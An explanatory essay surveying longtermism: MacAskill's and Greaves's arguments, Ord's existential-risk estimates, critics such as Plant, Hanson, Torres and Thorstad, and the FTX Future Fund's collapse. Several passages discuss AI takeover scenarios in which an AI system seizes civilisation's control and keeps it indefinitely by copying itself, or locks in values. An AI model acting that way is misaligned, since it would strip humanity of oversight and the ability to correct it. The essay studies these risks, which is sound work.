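MacAskill first defined longtermism as the view that the value of our actions depends most on how they affect the very long-run future. By 2019 he had decided to call that claim "strong longtermism" and to keep the plain word for something weaker. He distinguished three views:

- longtermism, which is particularly concerned with making the long-run future go well
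- strong longtermism, on which long-run outcomes are what we should be most concerned about
- very strong longtermism, on which long-run outcomes are overwhelmingly important.

He thought Beckstead's main thesis was close to strong longtermism, though the dissertation's title suggested very strong longtermism. In November 2021 he settled on simpler wording. A longtermist now only had to believe that making the long-term future better is *a* key moral priority today, while a strong longtermist believes that it is *the* key one.

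The word "strong" makes a large practical difference. If a government spent 1 per cent of its budget on protecting people who will live after 2200, a longtermist might be satisfied, but a strong longtermist would question spending any of the other 99 per cent on something less valuable.

In explaining the change, MacAskill guessed that most people would find the weak claim attractive, whereas even supporters of the strong claim found it unintuitive. He thought longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public came to see the long run as one important priority and acted on it. He also noted that environmentalists say protecting the environment is important without claiming that it always comes first, and that the only movements he could think of that claimed their cause always came first were totalitarian Marxism and fascism.

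The change made the debate clearer, because someone who accepts one claim can now see that she hasn't yet accepted the other. It is more questionable as persuasion. Bostrom, Beckstead and MacAskill himself had argued for something close to the strong claim, which could justify moving money from malaria to AI. The weak claim doesn't rank causes, so a newcomer who agrees that future people matter may think she has accepted the case for the movement's priorities when she has accepted only its least controversial part. MacAskill published his reasoning, so this was hardly a deception, but he did choose the word's meaning partly because it would win support.

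He also hoped to standardise the word before a worse meaning stuck, but he only partly succeeded. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, still use plain "longtermism" for the strong claim. They also argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of it, and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

The 2019 post defined the weak view more fully, as the view that people at future times matter just as much as people today, that society currently favours people alive now, and that we should act to correct this. This definition has the odd consequence that longtermism would become false if society ever cared enough about the future. MacAskill welcomed this because nobody would then need the idea.

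A forum user called Larks objected to the first clause, which required equal weight for future people. Larks argued that many people, even at effective altruism events, seemed to give future generations no weight at all, so someone who applied a modest discount ought to count as a longtermist. MacAskill replied that economists typically use a pure time preference of about 1.5 per cent a year, which makes anything beyond a few centuries practically irrelevant, and he wanted a definition that excluded this view. He cited his own survey as evidence that the equal-weight clause had broad appeal. David Moss, another researcher, answered that such survey questions inflate agreement because people dislike saying that anybody matters less, and that his own results were quite different. The 2021 wording doesn't mention equal weight.

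### Strong longtermism, stated exactly

The original definition also had a technical flaw. Suppose every option open to a donor would do about 1,000 units of good in the far future and between 1 and 10 units in the next century. Nearly all the value of each option lies in the far future, but the donor should still choose based on the next century, because that is when the options differ.

Greaves and MacAskill avoid this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* by comparing options. Their axiological version, which is about what is best, says that in the most important decisions facing people today:

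1. every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future
2. every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The deontic version says that people facing those decisions ought to choose an option with both features. The far future begins about 100 years after the decision, and "best" means best given what the person knows at the time.

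The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* applied its claim to "a wide class of decision situations". By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill were defending it only for the most important decisions, which exclude everyday choices such as picking a dentist. They mean decisions about how a society or an individual spends money when any cause is allowed, and about which career a person chooses.

### Asteroids, AI and bed nets

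Greaves and MacAskill start by assuming a total utilitarian view of value with no pure time preference, and they judge uncertain options by expected value. They then look for something that does far more good in the distant future than the best charities do in the near future. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. This figure excludes any effects of the nets after the first century.

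They need an estimate of how many people there will be. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, because even a small chance of settling the galaxy adds an enormous number of expected lives. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they also use 10^18 and a "restricted" estimate of 10^14, which assumes humanity stays on Earth for another million years with ten billion lives per century.

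A large future is irrelevant if nobody can affect it, and the effects of most actions probably fade. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions last once the world enters them. An extinct species stays extinct, and an AI system that took control of civilisation might keep control indefinitely, because it could copy itself and would not age. If people can change the chance of the world ending up in one lasting condition rather than another, the effects of their work could last too.

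The paper puts these values on $100 of spending:

| Use of $100 | Lives, if 10^24 are to come | Lives, if 10^18 | Lives, if 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, near-future effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
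| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid figures are the easiest to check. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would cut this risk by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would then lower the risk of extinction by 1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 3 in a trillion. At a cost of $1.2 billion, each $100 lowers the risk by about 3 × 10^−19. Multiplying this by the number of future lives gives the expected number of lives saved per $100.

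A warning helps only if people can act on it. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he was surprised to learn that none of the proposed ways of deflecting asteroids would work on one that size. Unless somebody invents a better method, most of the assumed reduction would therefore have to come from stockpiled food and shelters.

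For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore lower the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Each $100 is a ten-millionth of the total, so it would lower the risk by one in a trillion. Even with only 10^14 future lives, that would save 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as spending the $100 on bed nets.

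On that restricted estimate, AI is the only option still open to a donor that beats bed nets. For anyone who doubts that people will settle space or that computers can be conscious, the paper's case for strong longtermism therefore depends on its AI figures, which are the least supported by evidence. The 0.1 per cent risk is cautious compared with the median answer of 5 per cent in the surveys the paper cites. But the assumed effect of spending $1 billion rests only on Greaves and MacAskill's judgement.

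The estimate could be wrong by a large factor without changing the result. AI work would do less good per dollar than bed nets only if $1 billion reduced the risk by less than about 1 in 400 million. But a critic can also doubt that the money would help at all, since research meant to make AI safer might make it more useful and speed up its development. If harm is as likely and as large as benefit, the expected gain is zero however many people the future holds. Greaves and MacAskill call this overly pessimistic, but they admit that their cost-effectiveness numbers are among the weakest points of the case, along with the difficulty of predicting our effects on the distant future.

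Proponents of strong longtermism argue that if no current project does more good than bed nets, a donor could pay for research to find one, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. This makes the view harder to refute, because a critic has to rule out future discoveries as well as present projects. It also makes the view less useful as advice, since a donor could accept it and still not know what to fund.

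AI also makes the argument more persuasive to people with person-affecting views, who may see little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future lives. If an AI system or a dictator equipped with one took over, there might still be a vast population, perhaps of conscious machines, whose lives could go well or badly. Most people who reject total utilitarianism would still want those lives to go well. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the strictest person-affecting views, on which futures containing different people cannot be compared, would not support even this preference. The argument would also fail under a modest rate of pure time preference.

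They take the danger of fanaticism seriously too. For a whole society, a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting disaster is not absurdly small, since cyclists wear helmets to guard against much smaller risks. But by the same arithmetic, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, and it is hard to find an everyday decision that depends on so small a chance. So the argument is less secure as a guide to individual donations than as a guide to government spending.

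### From what is best to what one ought to do

People often have no duty to do what is best. A parent may save her own child instead of two strangers, and a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need a second argument to get from value to duty:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition is involved, and the personal cost is comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
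2. In the most important decisions facing people today, all three conditions hold.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

If the options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future, the deontic version follows. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the first premise closely resembles the principle behind Singer's drowning child example. Someone who accepted that principle for famine relief in Bengal will find the premise hard to reject here.

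One objection is that tiny benefits to a huge number of people cannot add up to a duty. A donor might think that slightly improving the prospects of each of a trillion future people cannot outweigh saving one child from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War may have a duty to do so because so much is at stake, even though his decision hardly changes any other person's prospects. A referee pointed out that the soldier doesn't have to abandon identified people whom he could have saved. This weakens the reply, though a donor to a malaria charity usually can't say which children she saves either.

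Another objection is that our choices determine who will be born, so future people can't complain that we failed to benefit them. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also undermine the duty to fight climate change, since nearly all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will affect which people are born.

The argument works best for someone who has already decided how much to give, or who has a free choice between two similar careers, because changing cause then requires little sacrifice. When the question is how much to give, the sacrifice may be large, and the paper sets no limit on what morality can demand. Greaves and MacAskill say only that rich societies, and most people in them, are nowhere near any plausible limit. They deny that the argument could justify atrocities, because prohibitions on atrocities are close to absolute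 and there is almost always another way to achieve the same long-term good. The second reason is a hope about the facts, so their denial depends mostly on the first.

### The Precipice

Ord wanted *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, to persuade people who had no interest in calculations like these. The book presents existential catastrophe as a betrayal of everything past generations built and a terrible harm to people alive at the time, as well as the loss of a vast future. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists had often discussed the subject in a "mathsy" way, with probabilities such as one in 10^20. He thought this was unnecessary because almost everyone can see that destroying everything they value would be bad.

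With this approach, much more depends on how large the risk is. Someone who multiplies by 10^24 lives can justify action against a minute danger, but an appeal to ordinary concern for humanity needs a danger that ordinary people would recognise as serious. Ord gave these estimates for existential catastrophe in the next 100 years:

| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
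| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other man-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

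Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent the loss of its future, even if people die from it much later. Unaligned AI means, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values.

For natural risks, Ord relied on our species' long record of survival, as Berger had in 2014. This method is of little use for dangers that people have created recently, because industrial civilisation is only a couple of centuries old. Ord pointed out that such a short record is compatible with a risk as high as 50 per cent per century.

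Ord estimated the existential risk from AI by multiplying two judgements. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, in line with surveys of AI experts and the public. If they did, he gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of staying in charge of its future, so the risk was 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent. The 20 per cent chance of failure reflected how hard safety researchers were finding the problem. He counted humanity losing control of its future as an existential catastrophe even if AI kept people alive for its own purposes.

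On these numbers, AI accounts for over half of the total risk. Its risk is three times that of engineered pandemics, 100 times that of nuclear war or climate change, and 100,000 times that of asteroids. Ord said that someone who put the AI risk at 2 per cent would not disagree with him very much, and that what people should do would not be very different. That is true when the alternative is asteroid defence. But at 2 per cent AI would rank below engineered pandemics, so the disagreement could matter a lot to someone choosing between a career in AI and one in biosecurity.

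The table also understates the case for preventing war. Ord thought that war between great powers contributed more than a percentage point of existential risk because it would make other disasters more likely. That is ten times his figure for nuclear war alone. His total of one in six assumes that people will respond to the dangers. If humanity mostly went on ignoring them, his estimate was one in three.

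### Can anyone check a one-in-ten risk?

Ord kept these guesses apart from the scientific evidence in the book. He told readers to treat them as the right order of magnitude, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. He still thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" for a whole book without saying whether he meant one in ten or one in a million.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA praised Ord for giving numbers but found his margin of error, a factor of three, surprisingly precise for this subject. One reader suggested that the margin might simply come from rounding, since a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be wrong by a factor of about three. Even if it does, that gives no reason to trust it. We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on 10 per cent of the days when she says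 10 per cent, but we can't test forecasts of human extinction that way.

MichaelA also couldn't tell what the AI estimate covered. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes power, but he mentions other dangers, such as deliberate misuse and people gradually handing decisions over to machines. If the one in ten estimate covers only a seizure of power, Ord must think the total risk from AI is higher.

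*Critical review of The Precipice* argues that AI and engineered pandemics are much less dangerous than Ord believes. This would not refute the modest claim that humanity should do more about existential risk. But Ord also claims that we live at a uniquely dangerous moment in history, and that claim depends on high risk estimates. Without AI and engineered pandemics, the risks in his table add up to about 1 in 18, nearly all of it from the "other" and "unforeseen" categories, which are even harder to check.

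Ord revisited his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, and said that none had moved very far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He conceded that his main AI scenario, in which agents pursue goals of their own, did not directly apply to language models, which are not inherently agents and are trained on a great deal of text about human values. He still expected that people would be able to build powerful agents from them, as companies have since done. He worried that competition between the largest technology companies would lead them to take more risks, but was encouraged that governments had begun to act.

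The estimate barely changed even though the technology turned out so differently, which is somewhat troubling. Perhaps the good and bad news balanced out, or perhaps the guess is so broad that almost no news would change it.

### The Global Priorities Institute

While Ord was writing for the public, Greaves was trying to interest academics. She was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018 to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good. It employed philosophers, economists and psychologists, including Greaves and MacAskill, who wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited the institute with creating a community of academics interested in these questions in its early years under Greaves.

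The institute held 20 workshops, ran a summer fellowship for young researchers, and trained economists who went on to universities such as Stanford and Chicago. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals, where referees with no stake in effective altruism could examine arguments that had mostly appeared on forums and in working papers. Staff also wrote some of the most detailed criticism of longtermism. David Thorstad, for example, argued that its supporters had greatly overestimated the value of reducing existential risk. The institute was therefore more than a publicity office, though its questions came largely from effective altruism.

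*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a free book from Oxford University Press edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, includes supporters and critics from philosophy, economics, law and other fields. One chapter, *Longtermist Political Philosophy* by Schmidt and Barrett (2023), suggests the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A parliament, unlike a single donor, can change the odds of a catastrophe by more than one in ten billion.

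The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason in its closing notice, but said that interested researchers would carry on many strands of its work. Bostrom's institute had closed fifteen months earlier, so Oxford had now lost the two centres where philosophers had done most to develop the case for prioritising the far future.

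## What did What We Owe the Future argue, and how was it received?

MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022. Ord had asked general readers to worry about humanity destroying itself, and MacAskill also asked them to care about how good the future would be if humanity survived. He argued that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives go better. He concluded that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which is the weaker form of longtermism.

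He supported the first claim with the example of a hiker who drops some glass on a trail, which is much like Beckstead's example of broken glass in the forest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander retells a variation by a forum user called Levin. The hiker leaves the glass, comes back ten years later, sees a child cut herself on it and asks how old she is. She is eight, so he decides that he did nothing wrong, because she didn't exist when he dropped it. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse. Alexander also wonders whether people's intuitions would change if someone else had left the glass. This question matters because many longtermist projects protect future people from dangers that the donor did not create.

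MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today. He thought people today could help them either by making civilisation last longer or by making life better for as long as civilisation lasts.

The three claims don't quite establish longtermism. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, points out that philosophers also count, that there could be many of them and that we can make their lives better, but this doesn't make helping philosophers a key moral priority. MacAskill can answer that future people vastly outnumber philosophers, but he still needs to show that a pound spent on the far future does a lot of good compared with a pound spent on, say, global poverty. Plant complains that the book never makes this comparison.

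### Was the end of slavery inevitable?

MacAskill judges long-term changes by multiplying three factors. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per year, persistence is how many years it lasts, and contingency is how much of this depended on a particular action. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) explain in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that judging contingency requires asking what would have happened without that action. For example, hunters probably wiped out the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, about 12,000 years ago. The loss is permanent, but MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because other hunters would have killed them later.

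MacAskill's main example is the abolition of slavery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world without mass slavery is better by 1 unit a year and lasts a million years. If slavery would otherwise have ended 300 years later, the abolitionists were responsible for 300 of those million years, a contingency of 0.0003. Their achievement is then worth 1 × 1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300 units. Now suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted the full million years. Contingency rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0003, or just over 0.1, and the achievement is worth about 100,000 units, nearly all of which come from that 10 per cent chance.

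MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one might put the odds at 50/50 that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery. Abolition was expensive for Britain. According to figures from the book that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the government paid slave owners £20 million, which was 40 per cent of the Treasury's yearly spending. Enforcing the ban on the slave trade cost almost 2 per cent of national income every year from 1807 to 1867. The Netherlands also had an advanced economy, but petitions against slavery there got almost no signatures.

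MacAskill relied heavily on the historian Christopher Brown, who argued that British abolitionism grew out of unusual conditions after the American Revolution. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, confirms that almost all recent scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He notes that Brown put more emphasis on the unusual moment, and MacAskill on the choices activists made.

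This supports MacAskill's claim that the British movement might not have happened when it did, but it is much weaker evidence that no later movement would have succeeded. Plant thinks abolition would probably have happened eventually, because in other rights movements many people had the same ideas at around the same time. He thinks even 300 years would be a generous estimate of the delay. MacAskill would reply that ideas about equality might not have spread so widely if a different culture had industrialised first. Neither of them can test what would have happened, and claiming an effect that lasts a million years requires much stronger evidence than claiming one that lasts three centuries.

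Others objected to MacAskill's choice of heroes. He admired Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery, and kept a picture of him on his desk. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises him for not mentioning Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln, and for treating slave revolts mainly as events that affected people's moral views. If war and revolt did much to end slavery, anyone who wants to copy the abolitionists would be wrong to expect moral argument alone to achieve as much.

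### How AI could make values permanent

Value lock-in happens when the values that guide society stop changing for a very long time. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. He thinks society is unusually malleable now, and that AGI could end this period.

The more familiar way is a takeover by AI systems whose goals might have no moral value. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had put the chance of such a takeover at about 3 per cent in the book, well below the 10 per cent that Ord gave for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. If a takeover happened, he thought the AI systems were as likely to kill people as to just take power from them. He therefore put his own chance of dying that way at roughly 1.5 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for cancer.

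AI could also make human values permanent, even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. Dictators grow old, and their successors often change course, but an AGI given a ruler's goals could enforce them long after his death. MacAskill asked listeners to imagine that Nero or Caligula had developed AGI. With perfectly obedient machines, such an emperor might have preserved slavery for ever and extended it to conscious computer programs, which would legally be property. MacAskill thinks our values are better than the Romans' but still very far from the best ones, so he would not want even well-meaning people today to make theirs permanent.

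*AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, makes the technical case in more detail. It claims that AGI would let people store a detailed description of almost any set of values without losing information, and build institutions that would very probably follow it faithfully until some outside force stopped them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up and defend such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years. That agreement would be very hard to secure, though a country that had already conquered its rivals would not need it.

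The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of the book but not with this part. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. Cities and companies can outlive their founders, and software can be copied for ever, yet all of them change. Immortality doesn't guarantee world domination either, since many immortal agents could compete with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill needs a scenario in which one AI very quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else, and he doubts this will happen. His examples of cities, companies and software show that lock-in wouldn't happen automatically, but nobody designed cities or companies to keep exactly the same values for ever. A regime that used AGI for this purpose might do much better.

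Hanson's objection to MacAskill's remedy is more worrying. MacAskill would ideally like humanity to have a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, when people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. He thinks they would have to lock in a few institutions to protect that debate, such as free speech and limits on how powerful one country can become, and he calls this the lock-in paradox. Hanson answers that any authority strong enough to limit competition between countries could also impose permanent values, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger.

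MacAskill gives a reason for wanting some agreement of this kind in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). If everyone could be sure that nobody would lock in their values, he argues, there would be less pressure to get to AGI first, so countries would be less likely to skimp on safety or use military force to stay ahead. This doesn't answer Hanson, but it shows that leaving the matter to competition is also risky.

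### More than preventing extinction

MacAskill thinks an obedient AGI in a dictator's hands could be about as frightening as an AI takeover, whereas someone who cared only about preventing extinction would count it as a success as long as people survived. So besides making AI safe, he wants to spread power widely and encourage countries to experiment with different political systems. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers the worst dictatorships, but MacAskill also cares about less drastic improvements in values.

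MacAskill worries less than many of his colleagues about human extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thinks it would be hard for climate change or nuclear war to kill everyone, and that survivors would probably rebuild. Within two weeks of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 30 per cent of homes had electricity again. His main doubt is whether survivors could industrialise again, because people have already burned most of the easily accessible coal. He sees leaving some for them as a reason to stop mining it.

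MacAskill also worries that technological progress might stop. People can already build nuclear weapons and may soon be able to make terrible diseases, so a civilisation stuck at this level for thousands of years would keep facing the same dangers. But faster progress could also produce more dangerous weapons, and Alexander doubts that anyone can be sure of speeding up only the good technologies.

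The journalist Kelsey Piper, who has often written sympathetically about effective altruism, reviewed *What We Owe the Future* for the magazine Asterisk. She warned that readers might mistake it for a standard introduction to longtermism, when its views are eccentric even within the movement. A newcomer who followed MacAskill's priorities might have found that many other longtermists were far more worried about AI takeover than he was.

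### The publicity campaign and the reviews

Leaders of effective altruism asked supporters in March 2022 to pre-order *What We Owe the Future*, five months before it came out, according to Astral Codex Ten. Magazines and newspapers then ran profiles and reviews, and MacAskill appeared on many podcasts and a late-night television show. The book went straight onto the New York Times bestseller list. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports that Elon Musk called it "a close match for my philosophy". Piper contrasts the book's launch with the modest launch of MacAskill's previous book and takes the difference as a sign of how rich and well connected the movement had become.

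Most of the general coverage was favourable. Prospect called the opening thought experiment, in which the reader imagines living through every human life in turn, "riveting". City Journal praised MacAskill for stating his views as clearly as slogans while defending them rigorously. Philosophers were often less impressed with how he defended his views. Plant enjoyed the book and wanted to share its enthusiasm, but sometimes felt that MacAskill was trying to persuade readers who wouldn't fully understand the problems with his argument. Reich and Manuali, in *The Long Long Long Run*, went further and asked whether philosophers should be salespeople.

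This complaint has some merit, because MacAskill had defended the stronger view in academic work. But he openly told 80,000 Hours that he was much less confident in strong longtermism and less happy to defend it in public. He also thought the difference hardly mattered yet, because society spent perhaps 0.1 per cent of its resources on the long-term future and he would be very happy with 1 per cent. That is a good reason for a government to start with the weaker view.

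The sharpest philosophical dispute was about population ethics. Plant thinks MacAskill makes his first claim seem easier to accept than it is by comparing distance in time with distance in space. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but most people in the far future are hypothetical, because our choices affect whether they will ever be born. Plant also questions whether we can make future people's lives better, since our choices change which people are born.

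In the book, MacAskill defends a critical-level view, but because he is uncertain which theory is right, he sets the level so low that the view is nearly the total view. Like Beckstead, he argues that anyone who thinks it bad to create miserable lives should also think it good to create happy ones. Plant objects that many philosophers deny this after serious reflection, and that MacAskill spends only about four pages defending the total view. It would have been fairer to tell readers in the first chapter that the case for preventing extinction depends partly on a disputed view. The case for preventing a permanent dictatorship depends less on that view.

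### Does longtermism excuse harm to people alive today?

The political attack began before the book came out. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued in essays published in 2021 that longtermism was a dangerous ideology. Torres reasoned that if trillions of future lives are at stake, a war or famine that humanity survives can look trivial, and a leader might justify almost any crime that seemed to make that future slightly more likely. Torres also cited Beckstead's suggestion that saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country.

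Singer raised a similar worry that October in his essay *The Hinge of History*. He warned that present problems can seem almost trivial compared with extinction, and recalled that Lenin and Stalin had used a glorious communist future to excuse their crimes. He didn't accuse any longtermist of wanting atrocities, but pointed out that Marx had not planned the terror either. Eight years earlier, he and Beckstead had argued for taking extinction seriously. He still thought preventing it was important, but now recommended doing so in ways that also help people alive today and in the near future.

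Defenders of longtermism reply that it is a view about what to prioritise and leaves ordinary moral rules in place. MacAskill wrote in the book that calculations which justify harming people for the greater good are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would have the best results. This answers the charge that longtermism requires atrocities, but it is less reassuring about a powerful person who accepts the enormous numbers and ignores the rules. It also doesn't answer the more ordinary complaint that money spent on the far future can't also be spent on poverty. MacAskill can only reply that society should pay for both, and that the far future currently gets very little.

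In a 2024 paper discussed by New Humanist, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group longtermism with transhumanism and several other ideas popular in Silicon Valley, and call them all direct descendants of the eugenics movement. Some people did promote several of these ideas, but where the ideas came from doesn't settle whether they are true.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, argued that a small group had built its own values into the study of existential risk, including total utilitarianism and the hope that advanced technology would bring a wonderful future. People who disagree about what humanity's potential is will disagree about which events would destroy it. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might go extinct separately from how bad that would be, and they wanted many more people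 to have a say in which risks to take.

One reply is that many people fear pandemics and AI without holding these values, and that today's voters may neglect future generations just as experts can. MacAskill also wants diverse values and widely shared power, which fits well with much of what Cremer and Kemp proposed. Their complaint about who makes the decisions is harder to dismiss, since a few very rich donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022, paid for most of the field.

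### The rise and fall of the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate interested in animal welfare when MacAskill persuaded him in 2012 to earn money and give it away, according to New Humanist. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and his fortune peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion.

In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead ran it and MacAskill was an adviser. They hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June, the fund had committed about $132 million. Its priorities included AI and biological risks, economic growth, relations between great powers, space governance and better ways for societies to reflect on their values. MacAskill's book argued for much the same range of work. For a few months, one of the largest funders in effective altruism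 had longtermism as its declared purpose.

The fund lasted less than nine months. In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them. Beckstead, MacAskill and the rest of the team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking billions of dollars of customers' money, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

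Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on whether future people count or how many there will be. But critics also blamed the way he reasoned. New Humanist describes his fall as a demonstration of the pitfalls of expected value, and some evidence supports this.

In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth, by creating another elsewhere, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anything is left is only 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. Beckstead and Thomas studied this recklessness in their paradox about the dying man. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified at his trial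 that he had talked about gambles of this kind, and the judge cited her testimony at his sentencing.

He held an unusually extreme view about risk, and believing in an enormous future can make such a view more dangerous by making the imagined gains larger. That doesn't show that philosophy caused the fraud. People who have never read decision theory also steal from customers, and he may have used these arguments to excuse what he wanted to do anyway. A competent expected-value calculation would also have included the customers' losses and the damage to every cause he supported. After the collapse, MacAskill condemned the idea that good ends could justify such conduct and pointed to the warning against it in his book. But such a warning is hard to rely on, because the person doing the calculation also decides whether to follow it.

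### MacAskill's later position

MacAskill left his post at Oxford in 2024 and now works at Forethought on what he calls "AGI preparedness", according to his website. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 Forethought essay series, he developed the part of his book about making the future better rather than longer. He weighed these two aims separately, as he later did in his critique of maxipok.

Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10 per cent of what it could. In expectation, we then lose 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the best possible future to the risk of not surviving, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much, to the shortfall among survivors. The result depends heavily on how good we expect the surviving civilisation to be. If it would achieve half of what is possible, the loss from the shortfall is only four times the loss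 from the risk, and if it would achieve 90 per cent, the risk is the larger loss. The bigger problem may also be harder to solve, because many people know what they would do to prevent a pandemic, but it is much less clear how to make a civilisation ten times better.

MacAskill admitted this in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue what that good society looks like". His proposals therefore start with keeping options open, by preventing dictatorship after AGI arrives and slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. He also wants people to decide what rights AI systems should have and who may settle space, because he thinks these decisions could soon become very hard to reverse.

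One of his suggestions is to make important commitments explicitly temporary. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of treaties on space and the rights of digital beings that would lapse unless governments renewed them. This partly addresses Hanson's worry about permanent central power, provided governments are still willing to let the treaties expire.

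## Can the far future be predicted and changed enough for the argument to work?

One easy reply to Bostrom and Beckstead is to give future people little weight. The philosopher David Thorstad instead grants that future people count fully, that creating happy people makes the world better and that expected value is the right guide. He argues that reducing existential risk may still be worth far less than its supporters think, because humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one.

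### What one safe century is worth

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

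At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*, which does not depend on the level of risk.

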